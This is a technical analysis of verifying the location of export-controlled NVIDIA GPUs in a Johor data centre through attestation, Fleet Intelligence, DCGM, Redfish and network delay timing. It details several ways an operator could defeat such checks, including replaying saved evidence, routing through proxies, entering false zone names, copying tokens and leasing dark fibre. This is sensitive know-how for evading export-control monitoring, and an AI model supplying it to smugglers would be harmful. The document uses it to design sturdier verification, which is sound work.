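A valid chain shows that a genuine GPU signed the report. To find out what the GPU was running, the verifier reads the version identifiers in the report and downloads the matching reference integrity manifests, one for the firmware stored on the card (which NVIDIA calls the VBIOS) and one for the driver package. Each manifest has its own signature and certificate chain, which the verifier checks in the same way. The verifier then compares the measurements in the report with the values the manifests allow, and a single mismatch makes the comparison fail.

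Anyone can download the manifests, so a regulator can look up the expected values without the operator's permission or a commercial relationship with NVIDIA. IETF's *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API* page shows how to query the public service, which returns names such as "NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05".

A match shows only that the GPU is running an unmodified copy of the version it reports, because the verifier picks the manifest for that version. The version may be old and have known security holes. BIS would have to set a minimum version itself and raise it when NVIDIA fixes an important flaw.

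The "driver" measurements are also misleading because they cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU at start-up. Neither the GPU nor NVIDIA's attestation checks the driver itself. The developer on NVIDIA's forum had modified the driver's kernel module, the part that runs with full privileges in the host's operating system, and was surprised that verification still passed. A reply in the thread explained that the driver package also contains the firmware.

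So an operator in Johor could run a modified driver and still receive a perfect result. The signature remains trustworthy because the driver never holds the GPU's private key, but the result doesn't show that telemetry passed through the driver is accurate.

Unlike the certificates for GPUs, those for manifests expire. In Intel's sample, the two for the firmware and driver expire in October and December 2027. If NVIDIA didn't renew one, a GPU with an older driver could start failing attestation even though the GPU hadn't changed. BIS should therefore look at which check failed before it asks the operator where the chip has gone.

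NVIDIA also puts some manifest certificates "on hold" to mark pre-release drivers. Until December 2024, its remote service passed GPUs with these drivers by default. It now passes them only if the requester opts in, and it includes a warning in the result. An auditor has little reason to accept that exception for a production fleet.

### The verifier's result

Two kinds of verifier can do all this checking. The local verifier, which nvattest uses by default, is software that anyone can run on their own computer. The NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service runs in NVIDIA's cloud, in a protected environment that is itself attested, according to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the service.

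Both return a result as a signed Entity Attestation Token, a short text file in a standard format. It contains an overall pass or fail and a set of claims for each GPU. The current version of NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists 31 claims per GPU, including the hardware model, a unique device identifier, the firmware versions, the state of each certificate, and whether secure boot was on and debugging was off. None of them covers the GPU's location or owner.

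According to the attestation service's privacy notice, NVIDIA collects the IP address from which a request arrives. This address doesn't reliably show where the GPU is, because it belongs to whoever submitted the evidence, and an operator can copy an evidence file from Shenzhen to a computer in Johor before submitting it.

One of the claims shows whether the nonce in the evidence matches the nonce in the request, but the person who submits the evidence supplies both. The nvattest tool also accepts evidence saved earlier in a file. An operator could therefore save evidence from a GPU in March, ship the GPU to Shenzhen in April, and submit the file with its original nonce in June. The nonces would match and the signature would be genuine, so nothing in the documented checks would cause a failure. A recent date on the result would not rule out this deception. BIS could detect it only if it had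 chosen a new nonce in June and looked for it in the result.

One GPU can sign as many reports as its operator requests, so eight valid reports need not come from eight GPUs. An auditor has to compare the device identifiers in the reports with the list and reject duplicates. Reports from different GPUs can legitimately share a nonce, as in Intel's sample, where the two GPUs have different identifiers and each signed with its own key.

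BIS would be safest running the local verifier on its own computer. BIS would then choose the nonces, receive the raw evidence from Johor and apply its own policy, which nvattest accepts as a file. NVIDIA's sample policy requires secure boot to be on and debugging to be off. BIS could add a minimum firmware version and a check against the 10,000 identifiers. It would also have the signed evidence on file if the operator later disputed a failure.

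Even then, BIS would depend on NVIDIA for the keys, the manifests and the revocation answers.

### A second verifier that relies on the first

Intel Trust Authority, Intel's attestation service, still depends on NVIDIA to check GPU evidence. A customer can send it evidence from an Intel processor and from the NVIDIA GPUs in the same server, and receive one combined token. Intel checks the processor's evidence itself, but it forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's remote service, checks that NVIDIA signed the response, and copies that response into its own token.

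Intel signs the combined token, but the GPU result in it comes from NVIDIA. Intel can instead use a local verifier, though that verifier still gets its manifests and revocation status from NVIDIA. The combined token is useful to a tenant who needs to know about both the CPU and the GPU. It doesn't give a regulator a check on the GPU that is independent of NVIDIA.

Under this arrangement, an outage can also look like a failed check. If NVIDIA's service is slow or unavailable, Intel returns an error instead of a token, and the nonce can expire during a long delay. Intel accepts at most eight GPUs per request, so one round of checks in Johor would take at least 1,250 requests. BIS should expect some of these to fail for reasons unrelated to the operator, and should let the operator try again with a new nonce.

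### Inside and outside confidential-computing mode

NVIDIA built GPU attestation for confidential computing, which requires both a GPU in the right mode and a processor with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The processor keeps the operator from reading the tenant's virtual machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a relying party that checks the signed statements from the processor and the GPU together. It also describes encryption on the links between GPUs and on the link to the processor.

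The processor's statement fills part of the gap that the modified driver exposed. It covers the tenant's virtual machine, including the driver if the tenant has set up the measurement properly, but not the operator's own software outside the virtual machine.

In this mode, the GPU will not accept work until it is marked "ready". NVIDIA notes that passing attestation does not do this automatically, so the tenant, or the software that manages the tenant's machines, must check the result and then give the command.

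None of this helps much with GPUs in ordinary mode, which many operators use. According to NVIDIA's white paper on the H100, the operator can switch modes by sending a command from the host or the BMC and then resetting the GPU. A location check that worked only in confidential-computing mode could therefore cover the fleet only if BIS or NVIDIA made that mode compulsory.

On Blackwell GPUs, NVIDIA's Corelib library can collect evidence without confidential-computing mode, by exchanging SPDM messages directly with the GPU's firmware. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the library, the evidence still consists mainly of a report with firmware measurements, the device's certificates and a nonce. The GPU's signature is no weaker, but no processor attests to the software around the GPU. This matters little for a location check that already treats the host as untrusted.

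Confidential-computing mode might make a location check harder to run. The operator hands the whole GPU to the tenant's virtual machine, so a monitoring program on the host may have no driver through which to request a signature. Going through the BMC may not work either, because in this mode the H100 closes every side path that could reach tenant data and limits the remaining ones to basic information about the card's health.

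Gu and colleagues measured a related restriction by reading the H100's entire block of control registers from the host. Registers are small memory locations through which software configures a chip. In ordinary mode, 7.94 per cent of the reads returned non-zero values, but in confidential-computing mode only 0.02 per cent (1,042 locations) did. NVIDIA hasn't published what those locations are for. A designer would need to find out whether the tenant, the host or the BMC can still request an attestation while a confidential workload is running.

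### Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin

NVIDIA's remote attestation service began with the H100 in July 2023 and added Blackwell in January 2025. The two GPU generations differ most in what they support outside confidential-computing mode.

| | Hopper | Blackwell | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service | H100 since July 2023 | Since January 2025 | No date in the service's release notes to August 2025 |
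| Intel Trust Authority, June 2026 | H100 listed | B200 listed | Not listed |
| Corelib, outside confidential-computing mode | Not listed | Listed | Not listed |
| Attestation in Fleet Intelligence | No | Yes | Yes |

The Hopper column probably explains why Fleet Intelligence monitors Hopper GPUs without attesting them. A Hopper GPU has a device key and can sign reports, but NVIDIA doesn't list it for Corelib. NVIDIA's developer guide mentions NVML as another way to collect evidence in ordinary mode, but doesn't specify which chips this works on. An operator with H100s should test whether it works on them before BIS concludes that H100s need physical inspections.

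NVIDIA's documents are sometimes inconsistent. *GPU Claims* defines one check as confirming that the chip is Ampere (the generation before Hopper) or Hopper, yet the Blackwell GPUs in Intel's sample pass it. Fleet Intelligence attests Vera Rubin, which Corelib doesn't list. The most likely reason is that some pages are out of date, but only a test on the actual chip, firmware and driver would resolve the discrepancies.

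Findings about one generation may not apply to the next either. Gu and colleagues tested only the H100, and their reading of the driver's code suggests that Blackwell can start the GSP through SEC2, a different route from Hopper's. Attestation also extends further into the network in the Vera Rubin generation. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists the NVLink 6 switch chip and the ConnectX-9 network card among the parts that can attest themselves, so an auditor could check more of a server.

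### AMD, Google and Caliptra

A check designed for NVIDIA's chips must be changed to work with another vendor's. AMD's Instinct accelerators, for example, would need AMD's certificates, reference values and revocation service. AMD's SEV-SNP is a separate technology that protects virtual machines on AMD CPUs, often in servers with NVIDIA GPUs.

Google's TPUs, its in-house AI chips, raise a different problem. Google has mostly kept them in its own data centers and rented out access, with its own security chips as the root of trust for its servers. In those data centers, Google makes the chip, runs the building and vouches for the keys. A tenant may accept this, but a regulator who doubted Google's word about a TPU's location would gain little from a signature that Google also controlled.

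Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust that chip makers can build into their processors. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started the project, which publishes the hardware design and the firmware. Outside engineers can therefore read how Caliptra derives its keys, whereas Gu and colleagues had to infer how the H100 derives its own. They still have to trust the manufacturer to build the published design and to handle each chip's secrets properly at the factory.

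### What a valid result proves

NVIDIA describes GPU attestation fairly narrowly, as proof that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware. Many rented GPUs don't offer their tenants even that proof, according to *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*. The table assumes that BIS chose the nonce, verified the evidence itself and found the device on its list, and that nobody has extracted the GPU's keys.

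| Question | Does a valid result answer it? | Reason, or what else BIS needs |
|---|---|---|
| Did a genuine GPU's key sign the reply? | Yes | The certificates lead to NVIDIA's root, and NVIDIA hasn't revoked them |
| Was the GPU running firmware that NVIDIA lists? | Yes, as measured when the firmware loaded | The measurements match the manifests, but BIS must set a minimum version |
| Did the GPU sign after BIS sent the request? | Yes | The signature covers BIS's nonce |
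| Where was the GPU? | No | Timing from a landmark server, or an inspection |
| Who owns or controls it? | No | Sales, export and transfer records |
| What software was the host running? | No | A processor's attestation can cover a tenant's virtual machine, but not the operator's host |
| What work was the GPU doing, and for whom? | No | Separate records or monitoring of the workload |
| Where will the GPU be an hour later? | No | Another check, with a new nonce and new timing |

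## Enrolling GPUs in a management service and establishing what each channel can do

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence collects attestation evidence automatically, so an operator with 1,250 servers would not have to type commands on each one. An agent, a small program on each server, requests evidence from the GPUs once a day and sends it to NVIDIA along with ordinary readings such as temperatures and error counts. The service is free, and NVIDIA designed it to help operators find faulty, overheating or idle GPUs.

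### From installation to the first attestation

Suppose the operator in Johor wants to enroll one of its eight-GPU servers. An administrator with root rights installs the agent as a software package. According to NVIDIA, this also installs the nvattest tool and Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), which takes readings from the GPUs. Linux then keeps the agent running in the background.

The administrator also needs an enrollment key, which someone on the operator's staff creates on the Fleet Intelligence website, choosing how long it stays valid. According to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, the staff can reuse the key on other servers until it expires or they revoke it. A single key could therefore enroll all 1,250. The key shows that its user has access to the operator's account, but not which machine they are enrolling or where it is.

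NVIDIA's *Usage* guide gives the steps that follow:

1. The agent checks that the server has a supported GPU, a recent enough driver, and working copies of DCGM and nvattest.
2. It sends the enrollment key to NVIDIA over HTTPS, the encrypted protocol that websites use.
3. NVIDIA's service returns a login token in a standard format called a JSON Web Token.
4. The agent stores the token on the server, together with the addresses for sending readings and logs and for obtaining nonces.

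The server should appear on the operator's dashboard within about five minutes. From then on, the agent uses the stored token whenever it sends data. The server opens these connections, so the operator's firewall only has to allow outbound connections to NVIDIA.

According to NVIDIA's *Configuration* guide, the agent by default sends health readings every minute, an inventory of the machine every hour, and attestation evidence every 24 hours. The administrator can shorten the inventory and attestation intervals to as little as five minutes. At that setting, each server would attest 288 times a day.

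Daily attestation is more frequent than the several checks a week that the Johor requirements call for, but it isn't unpredictable. A timer on the operator's own machine starts each round. The agent adds a random delay, but according to the code's documentation, pkg.go.dev's *attestation* (2026), its purpose is to keep thousands of servers from contacting NVIDIA at once. NVIDIA says checks can also run on demand, but its configuration guide has no setting that would let an outside auditor start one.

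The stored address for nonces suggests that NVIDIA's service chooses them. If so, NVIDIA can tell that a signature is recent, but BIS would have to trust NVIDIA's report of this or send its own nonces by another route.

### What the administrator can change or stop

The operator's administrator controls every step of this process on the server. The right-hand column below is partly inference, because NVIDIA doesn't document what it sees in each case.

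| Part of the process | What the administrator can do | Likely result at NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
| Check before enrollment | Override a failure with the "force" option | An enrolled machine that may have no supported GPU |
| Health readings | Leave out categories, turn off individual monitors, or alter the values | Missing or false readings |
| Hourly inventory | Change the interval or disable it | An out-of-date list of parts |
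| Attestation | Change the interval or disable it while other data continues | A machine that looks healthy but has no recent signature |
| DCGM | Stop it | A machine that is online but sends little GPU data |
| Network route | Use a proxy or block the traffic | The proxy's address, or silence |
| The agent | Stop, un-enroll or uninstall it | Silence |

All of this is normal for software that customers install on their own machines. For example, an administrator should un-enroll a server before scrapping it, because un-enrolling deletes the login token, the enrollment key and the stored addresses. But all of this also means that NVIDIA cannot distinguish between a stopped agent, a cut cable and a server being shipped to Shenzhen.

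The service quickly detects when a machine stops reporting. The agent sends a heartbeat with each export, and the dashboard shows when NVIDIA last heard from each machine, according to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes for versions 1.1 to 1.6. But users can delete machines from the inventory, according to the same notes, and since version 1.4, if one GPU in a server isn't visible to the driver, the agent reports only the others. An eight-GPU server with one missing could therefore appear as a normal entry with seven. An auditor who only counts dashboard entries will miss these gaps, so BIS needs to compare the dashboard with its own list of 10,000.

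The agent also has a testing option that injects artificial faults. An operator could use it to give a GPU a convincing history of errors before reporting it broken and shipping it away. Someone with root access could fabricate those errors anyway, but the option makes it easier.

### A login for the machine and a signature from the chip

The agent's login token authenticates an enrolled machine, while the GPU's signature authenticates a chip. An auditor who confuses the two could accept a working login as proof that eight particular GPUs are present.

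The token is stored as text in a database on the host, where the administrator can read it. NVIDIA doesn't describe any mechanism that ties it to the server's hardware, so a copy would probably work on another computer. The machine's own identifier isn't much stronger. The agent normally reads it from a table in the server's firmware, but a log message in NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting* guide shows that if this fails, the agent tries a file, which an administrator can edit.

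If staff in Johor replace a failed GPU, the server logs in with the same token, but the new chip signs with a different key. If the operator instead copies the token to a laptop in Johor and ships the server to Shenzhen, the laptop could log in every minute and send plausible temperatures for eight GPUs, but it couldn't supply the GPUs' signatures without getting them from the chips in Shenzhen.

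The inventory includes a serial number and another unique identifier for each GPU, along with the server's hostname and the time it last started. The host reports these fields and no GPU signs them, so they don't prove a GPU's identity. They can also be wrong by accident. Version 1.3 of the service fixed a fault that showed duplicate serial numbers for GB200s, a Blackwell product. BIS should therefore use the serial numbers only to help people find the right machine.

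Since version 1.5, customers have also been able to request an inventory report as a PDF digitally signed by NVIDIA. This is better than a screenshot because it shows that the report came from NVIDIA's service and has not been edited since. But the GPUs themselves do not sign the report, and it may include false information that an operator's host supplied.

The service keeps data for 365 days by default, and the customer can change that period. If BIS might need the records as evidence in a prosecution two years later, it should keep its own copies.

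### What the service knows about place

NVIDIA now promotes Fleet Intelligence as a way to verify where products are. Its documentation lists several pieces of information related to location. It gives the source of some of them, and an operator can control all of those.

Of the data collected, the public IP address is the most useful for verifying location, because it identifies the point where a server's traffic reaches the internet. Commercial databases match these addresses to countries, and they are usually right when nobody is trying to disguise a server's location. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists tracing external access, auditing, and identifying connections to the public internet as reasons for collecting the address, but not verifying location.

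The agent's proxy setting makes the address easy to disguise. A proxy is an intermediate server that passes traffic on, and many data centers use one for ordinary security reasons. If servers in Shenzhen sent their traffic through a proxy in Johor, NVIDIA would receive it from a Malaysian address. Even if a site doesn't disguise its address, all 1,250 servers may share one public address, so the address can't show where an individual server is.

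The agent also reports each server's private IP address and the hardware address of its network card. These help an administrator map a local network but do not show which country the server is in. The private address in NVIDIA's example, 10.10.10.128, could be used in thousands of buildings at once.

NVIDIA's user guide suggests grouping machines into "compute zones" by data center, state or country. In version 1.1, staff assigned the zones on the dashboard. Since version 1.4.1, the agent has assigned them "automatically". The agent's enrollment command has an option for the zone's name, and the agent stores whatever the administrator types, so the zone is not a measured location. Someone in Shenzhen could type "Johor", or change the name later by running the command again.

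Customers' programs can retrieve two location fields through the service's API, one of them for the compute zone. Version 1.9 renamed the fields from "geoLocation" and "computeZoneGeoLocation" to "location" and "computeZoneLocation", according to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes. The notes don't explain how the service fills in either field. It could use the IP address, the zone's name, a measurement or something the customer entered.

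The same release renamed "integrityCheck" to "verificationCheck". The old name shows that the check is about the GPU's integrity, but an auditor who saw a location and a successful verification check in the same record could easily conclude that NVIDIA had verified the location.

### No documented timing function

In December 2025, Reuters described a timing function that would estimate where chips are. An NVIDIA official said it would locate them about as accurately as other internet-based services do, according to the version of the report in The Standard. That would be accurate enough to suggest a country, but those services don't have to withstand an operator trying to hide the location of smuggled chips.

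A year later, NVIDIA's public documentation still doesn't describe such a function, and the source code shows no sign of one. The packages in version 1.2.1 of the agent, released in April, cover attestation, enrollment, data export, machine information and similar tasks, but not location or timing (NVIDIA, 2026). The attestation record contains the evidence, the certificate, the nonce and the time the nonce was last refreshed, but no round-trip time. None of the monitoring components in the configuration guide times replies to establish location. Version 1.2.1 is not the newest, so an auditor should repeat this search on the version the operator runs.

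The closest thing in the release notes is a set of latency measurements, added in version 1.5, that time the delivery of a machine inventory to NVIDIA. NVIDIA says they are for monitoring performance and troubleshooting. Delivering the inventory doesn't require a GPU to sign anything. The troubleshooting guide also includes instructions for administrators to "ping" NVIDIA's server, but only to check the connection.

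Some press coverage has made more confident claims, which the documentation doesn't support. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, wrote that the data can pinpoint where each GPU is operating. EconoTimes mentioned communication delays without giving a source.

Still, NVIDIA may have an undocumented timing function. Its servers could time messages without any special code in the agent, for example by recording when they issue a nonce and when the signed evidence arrives. But this interval includes the time the agent takes to start the attestation tool and the time the GPU takes to sign. If these together took half a second, the distance bound would be about 50,000 kilometres, which is more than the distance between any two places on Earth.

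NVIDIA could get a shorter time by measuring only the opening of the network connection, but a proxy in Johor could complete this step for a server in Shenzhen without any GPU signing it.

NVIDIA doesn't disclose where its server is, and the server's location also limits what a fast reply can show. San Francisco, for example, is roughly 11,000 kilometres from Shenzhen and 13,600 from Johor. A fast reply to a server in San Francisco could never show that a GPU was in Johor and not in Shenzhen, because Shenzhen is closer. Before BIS accepts a location from Fleet Intelligence, it should ask NVIDIA which message the service times, whether the GPU's signature covers that message, and where the timing server is.

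### Monitoring covers more GPUs than attestation

The agent's enrollment check accepts NVIDIA data-center GPUs from the Ampere, Ada Lovelace, Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations. NVIDIA added Ampere and Ada Lovelace in version 1.4 of the service. But attestation works only on Blackwell and newer chips and, according to the installation guide, only on systems that are not in confidential-computing mode.

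The second limit is easy to overlook because NVIDIA built GPU attestation for confidential computing. Suppose the fleet in Johor had 4,000 Hopper chips and 6,000 Blackwell chips, and a bank rented 1,000 of the Blackwell chips in confidential-computing mode. The operator could enroll all 10,000 chips, but the service would attest only the 5,000 Blackwell chips outside that mode. Including the bank's chips in the location check would require either another way to request their signatures or an inspection.

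Hopper chips are likely to remain without attestation in the service for some time. The NVIDIA official Reuters quoted said that Blackwell had more security features for attestation than Hopper or Ampere, and that the company was examining options for the older generations. NVIDIA's current installation guide still lists Hopper as supported without attestation.

The gap also means that the number of GPUs that sign daily evidence could be much smaller than NVIDIA's figure of more than 100,000, which Martin reports as the number that the service monitors. NVIDIA hasn't said how many of the monitored GPUs are Blackwell or newer, how many are in confidential-computing mode, or how many belong to the foreign neoclouds that must now enroll. NVIDIA also says that it operates hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own DGX Cloud, but not whether the total includes any of them.

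### DCGM and other local tools

NVIDIA's *Architecture* guide shows that GPU readings in Fleet Intelligence pass through the driver, then the NVIDIA Management Library, then DCGM, and finally the agent before they leave the server. The operator controls all four software layers. If DCGM stops, the agent loses most of its GPU data but can keep reporting on the processor, memory and disks.

DCGM is much older than Fleet Intelligence and works without it or an NVIDIA account. Administrators use DCGM to monitor GPUs, run stress tests and diagnose faults, and they can connect it to their own dashboards. Jacobs describes it as a local diagnostic tool that lacks a central view of the fleet.

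Unlike the agent, DCGM can also change a GPU's settings. An administrator can use it to cap power, fix the clock speed or switch memory error correction on and off. NVIDIA promises that the agent is read-only, but the agent gets its readings from a DCGM service that has write authority. Anyone who approves a new version of the agent should therefore check that it still uses DCGM only for readings.

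DCGM has little value as evidence for a location check because everything it reports comes from the host. It is more useful for following up a failure. If a GPU in Johor stops signing, an honest operator can run DCGM's tests, find out whether the chip is faulty and have it ready for inspection within the 14-day limit.

### The BMC and Redfish

Out-of-band management gives administrators much more control over the server. They usually control the BMC through Redfish, a standard from DMTF, the industry body that also publishes SPDM. With Redfish, one management program can send commands over HTTPS to servers from different makers.

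With an administrator's account, a person or program can typically use Redfish to:

- list the server's parts and read its temperatures, fan speeds and power draw
- turn the server on, restart it, or cut its power without warning
- update the firmware of the BMC and of other parts, which may include the GPUs
- start the server from a remote disk image and install a new operating system
- create, change or delete the BMC's accounts

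The exact list depends on the server's maker. Many BMCs accept only firmware signed by the maker, but they usually don't require separate approval to cut the power. Someone with the right password could shut down all 1,250 servers in Johor with one short script.

The BMC runs independently of the host's operating system, but the operator owns the management network, holds the passwords and can unplug the cable. NVIDIA can't log in to the BMCs in Johor unless the operator gives it access. A dishonest operator could therefore block a location check run through the BMC, just as it could stop an agent on the host.

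Even so, the BMC could be useful for attestation. Recent versions of Redfish define a request in which the requester supplies a nonce and the BMC returns a component's signed SPDM measurements. On a server that supports this for its GPUs, a verifier could obtain evidence without the host's driver or the Fleet Intelligence agent. The server must be running, though, because a GPU without power can't sign.

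Redfish has standard roles for administrators, operators and read-only users. A read-only account may not be enough for a location service, because Redfish treats the request for signed measurements as an action, and actions usually need more than read-only rights. An engineer should test which role the server requires. If that role can also reset the machine, the location service would gain write authority it doesn't need. The operator could avoid this by running its own small program that holds the BMC password and forwards only attestation requests.

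### Comparing the channels

The table lists GPU attestation separately from the software that transmits it, because the same signed report can come through the Fleet Intelligence agent, a command-line tool or, on some servers, the BMC.

| | Fleet Intelligence readings | GPU attestation | DCGM | BMC through Redfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who authenticates to whom | The enrolled machine logs in to NVIDIA with a token, and NVIDIA's server shows the machine a web certificate | The GPU proves its identity to the verifier | Local programs rely on the host's accounts and permissions | A person or program logs in to the BMC, which shows a certificate |
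| Which key signs | NVIDIA's key normally signs the token, but no key signs the readings | The GPU's attestation key signs the report | None | The maker's key usually signs firmware updates, but no key signs ordinary readings |
| What it reads | Temperatures, errors, usage, parts, IP addresses and the zone's name | The GPU's identity and firmware measurements | GPU health, usage and test results | Parts, sensors, power and event logs |
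| What it can change | Nothing on the host or GPU, according to NVIDIA | Nothing | Power caps, clock speeds and some other GPU settings | Power, firmware, operating system and accounts |
| Who can switch it off | The operator, or NVIDIA by refusing the token | The operator, by blocking requests or cutting power | The operator | The operator |

A GPU's signature is equally strong whether it arrives through the agent or the BMC, since neither holds the key. BIS therefore gains no extra assurance about a chip's identity by using the BMC, the more powerful channel. Using the BMC is justified only if its practical advantages, such as reaching GPUs whose host software the operator has handed over to a tenant, outweigh the added risk of a login that might also be able to turn off the server.

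## Measuring how far away a GPU can be

BIS cannot get a reliable measurement of a GPU's location from either the Fleet Intelligence agent or the BMC. It needs a landmark server to send the GPU a nonce and time the reply. Converting that time into a distance takes little arithmetic, but it requires the signal's speed and the time the GPU takes to answer, both of which are easy to get wrong.

### The distance bound

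Suppose a GPU is d kilometres from the landmark server. The nonce has to travel at least d kilometres to reach the GPU, and the reply has to travel at least as far to get back. If v is the signal's speed, the two journeys take at least 2d/v. The GPU also needs time to answer. Call the least time in which a genuine chip can do so t. Then:

round-trip time ≥ 2d/v + t

Rearranging this gives the distance bound:

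d ≤ (v/2) × (round-trip time − t)

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. They have to go to the GPU and back, so each millisecond of the round trip that remains after subtracting t allows for 100 kilometres of distance. If a landmark server in Singapore gets its reply after 12 milliseconds and t is 2 milliseconds, the GPU is at most 1,000 kilometres away.

The GPU may be much closer than the maximum distance calculated from the delay, because cables rarely follow a straight line and routers hold messages in queues. In an example from IAPS's 2024 report, by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, a chip in Tokyo replies to a landmark server in Osaka. The cities are about 400 kilometres apart, but the measured one-way time of 4.665 milliseconds gives a maximum of 933 kilometres. Added delay always increases this maximum, so an operator who slows the replies from GPUs in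 Shenzhen makes them look farther from Singapore, when it needs them to look nearer.

Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there takes at least 26 milliseconds in fibre. A reply from Johor has a travel time of well under one millisecond if the line is direct. Even if the operator's internet provider routed everything through Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away, the round trip would take about six milliseconds. The gap between six and 26 milliseconds makes Johor fairly easy to check.

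### Which signal speed to use

Light travels at 300 kilometres per millisecond in a vacuum and at about two-thirds of that speed in glass. Radio and laser links through the air come close to the vacuum speed. A cautious verifier should use 300, because the operator chooses the route and could send its messages over faster links than ordinary fibre. At that speed, the shortest possible round trip falls from 26 milliseconds to about 17 for Shenzhen, and from 20 to about 13 for Hainan.

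The ten-millisecond limit suggested for Johor would exclude Hainan whether the signal travelled through fibre or a vacuum. It corresponds to 1,000 kilometres in fibre or 1,500 in a vacuum, and Hainan is 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. A limit of 18 milliseconds would exclude Hainan only if BIS could be sure that nobody had built a faster link.

Cautiously assuming that signals travel at the vacuum speed of light produces a larger bound from the same reply. Brass and Aarne experimented with real reply times and thought this assumption might cause honest chips to fail in more than half of cases. For the chip in Tokyo, using 300 kilometres per millisecond increases the bound from 933 to 1,400 kilometres. Shanghai is only about 1,360 kilometres from Osaka, so the larger bound no longer rules it out, and an honest chip narrowly fails.

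A landmark server in Tokyo would solve this without weakening the check. An honest operator can also pay for a more direct line. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that location verification is a cheap way for owners to show that they still have their chips. If so, asking them to pay for the line seems fair.

### Private lines and typical network speeds

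An attacker cannot reduce a reply's delay below the physical minimum, but can make it shorter than on the ordinary internet, which is far slower than that minimum. Dorsey (2026) wrote in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that attackers can only add delay, which is true of the physical minimum. Avellar and Grunewald warn that attackers can also reduce delay by leasing dark fibre, which is cable that a company has laid but not put into use. In Brass and Aarne's data, a message from Shanghai took 24 milliseconds to reach Osaka, although light in a straight fibre would need about seven. A smuggler with a private line could save much of the difference.

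Dark fibre threatens any check that relies on typical network speeds. A later design document from IAPS recommends such a check. Landmark servers would ping one another over known distances, and the measurements would produce a curve showing the greatest likely distance for each delay, with about 95 per cent of observations below it. When nobody is cheating, this gives tighter limits on distance than the speed of light does. But about one observation in 20 comes from farther away than the curve allows, and a smuggler would look for such a route or lease one.

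Brass and Aarne put the price of dark fibre at roughly $100 to $1,500 per mile per month. At those rates, 2,600 kilometres would cost between about $160,000 and $2.4 million a month, although the price of a line under the South China Sea might be quite different. The lower figure wouldn't deter someone hiding 400 GPUs worth tens of thousands of dollars each.

Added delay can also mislead a system that reports a single best guess of a chip's position. Brass and Aarne cite a 2010 study by Gill and colleagues in which attackers shifted the estimated position by up to 1,000 kilometres, with a 74 per cent chance of escaping detection, by delaying some replies. Delaying replies doesn't work against a strict bound, because it only enlarges the area in which the chip could be. BIS could use best guesses to decide where to send inspectors, but it should rely only on the bound to pass a GPU.

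### How long a GPU takes to sign

The value of t needs as much care as the speed. Suppose a GPU can sign in 5 milliseconds but BIS believes that it needs at least 25. A reply from Shenzhen over a perfect fibre takes 31 milliseconds, 26 for travel and 5 for signing. BIS subtracts 25 and calculates from the remaining 6 that the GPU is within 600 kilometres of Singapore. The 20-millisecond error lowers the calculated maximum distance by 2,000 kilometres, or by 3,000 if BIS uses the vacuum speed.

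Setting t to zero removes this danger but counts all the signing time as distance. If signing took 50 milliseconds, every GPU in Johor would appear to be up to 5,000 kilometres away, even if signals are assumed to travel at the fibre speed, and none would pass. BIS therefore needs to know the chip's shortest signing time and how much its signing time varies. With a limit of about 13 milliseconds and a few milliseconds of genuine network delay, the check could allow for a variation of roughly ten milliseconds. If signing time varied more than that, GPUs in Johor would often fail because they signed slowly.

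There seems to be no public figure for the signing time. Customers have had little reason to ask for one, because the attestation handshake typically happens only once, at start-up, according to NVIDIA. Without a figure, BIS can't tell whether signed replies from Johor would arrive within the limit.

An engineer could measure the signing time by putting a landmark server in the same room as the GPU, which nearly eliminates travel time, and taking the fastest of several thousand replies. The result would apply only to that chip, firmware version and clock setting, and an administrator can change the clock speed through DCGM. If the security processor sped up as well, a chip that normally signs in 100 milliseconds might do it in 80, and the operator could hide the same 2,000 kilometres of distance.

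### Distance-bounding protocols

The cryptographers Stefan Brands and David Chaum found a way to keep the slow signature out of the timed exchange. Their *Distance-Bounding Protocols* (1993) works roughly like this:

1. The device chooses a string of secret random bits and sends the verifier a commitment to them, which is like a sealed envelope: the verifier can't read the bits yet, and the device can no longer change them.
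2. The verifier sends one random bit and starts a clock.
3. The device compares that bit with its next secret bit, immediately answers 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, and the verifier stops the clock.
4. They repeat this for the rest of the string.
5. The device then opens the commitment and signs a record of every bit exchanged, and nobody times this step.

The verifier checks the signature and all the answers, and uses the slowest round to calculate the distance. An impostor closer to the verifier than the device is doesn't know the secret bits and has to guess each answer. The chance of guessing 32 in a row correctly is about one in four billion.

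A chip can do the comparison in the third step in far less than a millionth of a second, and light travels less than 300 metres in that time. BIS could therefore set t to zero and count the small delays inside the server as distance without losing much precision.

On the internet, it would make sense for each round to carry 128 random bits instead of one. Queues can delay any single message, so the slowest of 32 rounds would often be far too slow. With 128 bits, nobody could guess even a single answer, so the landmark server could safely use the fastest round. IAPS's design document similarly recommends sending about 20 pings in a row and taking the shortest time. Twenty measurements would require 20 signatures with ordinary signed replies, but only one with a distance-bounding protocol.

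The timed answers locate whichever machine produces them. Because a GPU has no network connection of its own, an engineer might let the host answer the fast rounds and have the GPU sign the record afterwards. The operator could then use an ordinary computer in Johor to answer the fast rounds, send the record to a GPU in Shenzhen, and return the signature a second later. Every check would pass, but BIS would have measured the distance to the computer in Johor rather than to the GPU.

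The measurement locates the GPU only if the GPU generates the secret bits itself, keeps them inside until the last round, and computes each answer in its protected firmware. The host can still carry the messages, since it can't predict the answers. If the GPU gave the secret bits to the driver in advance to save time, the driver could forward them to the computer in Johor. The measurement also assumes that nobody has copied the GPU's signing key.

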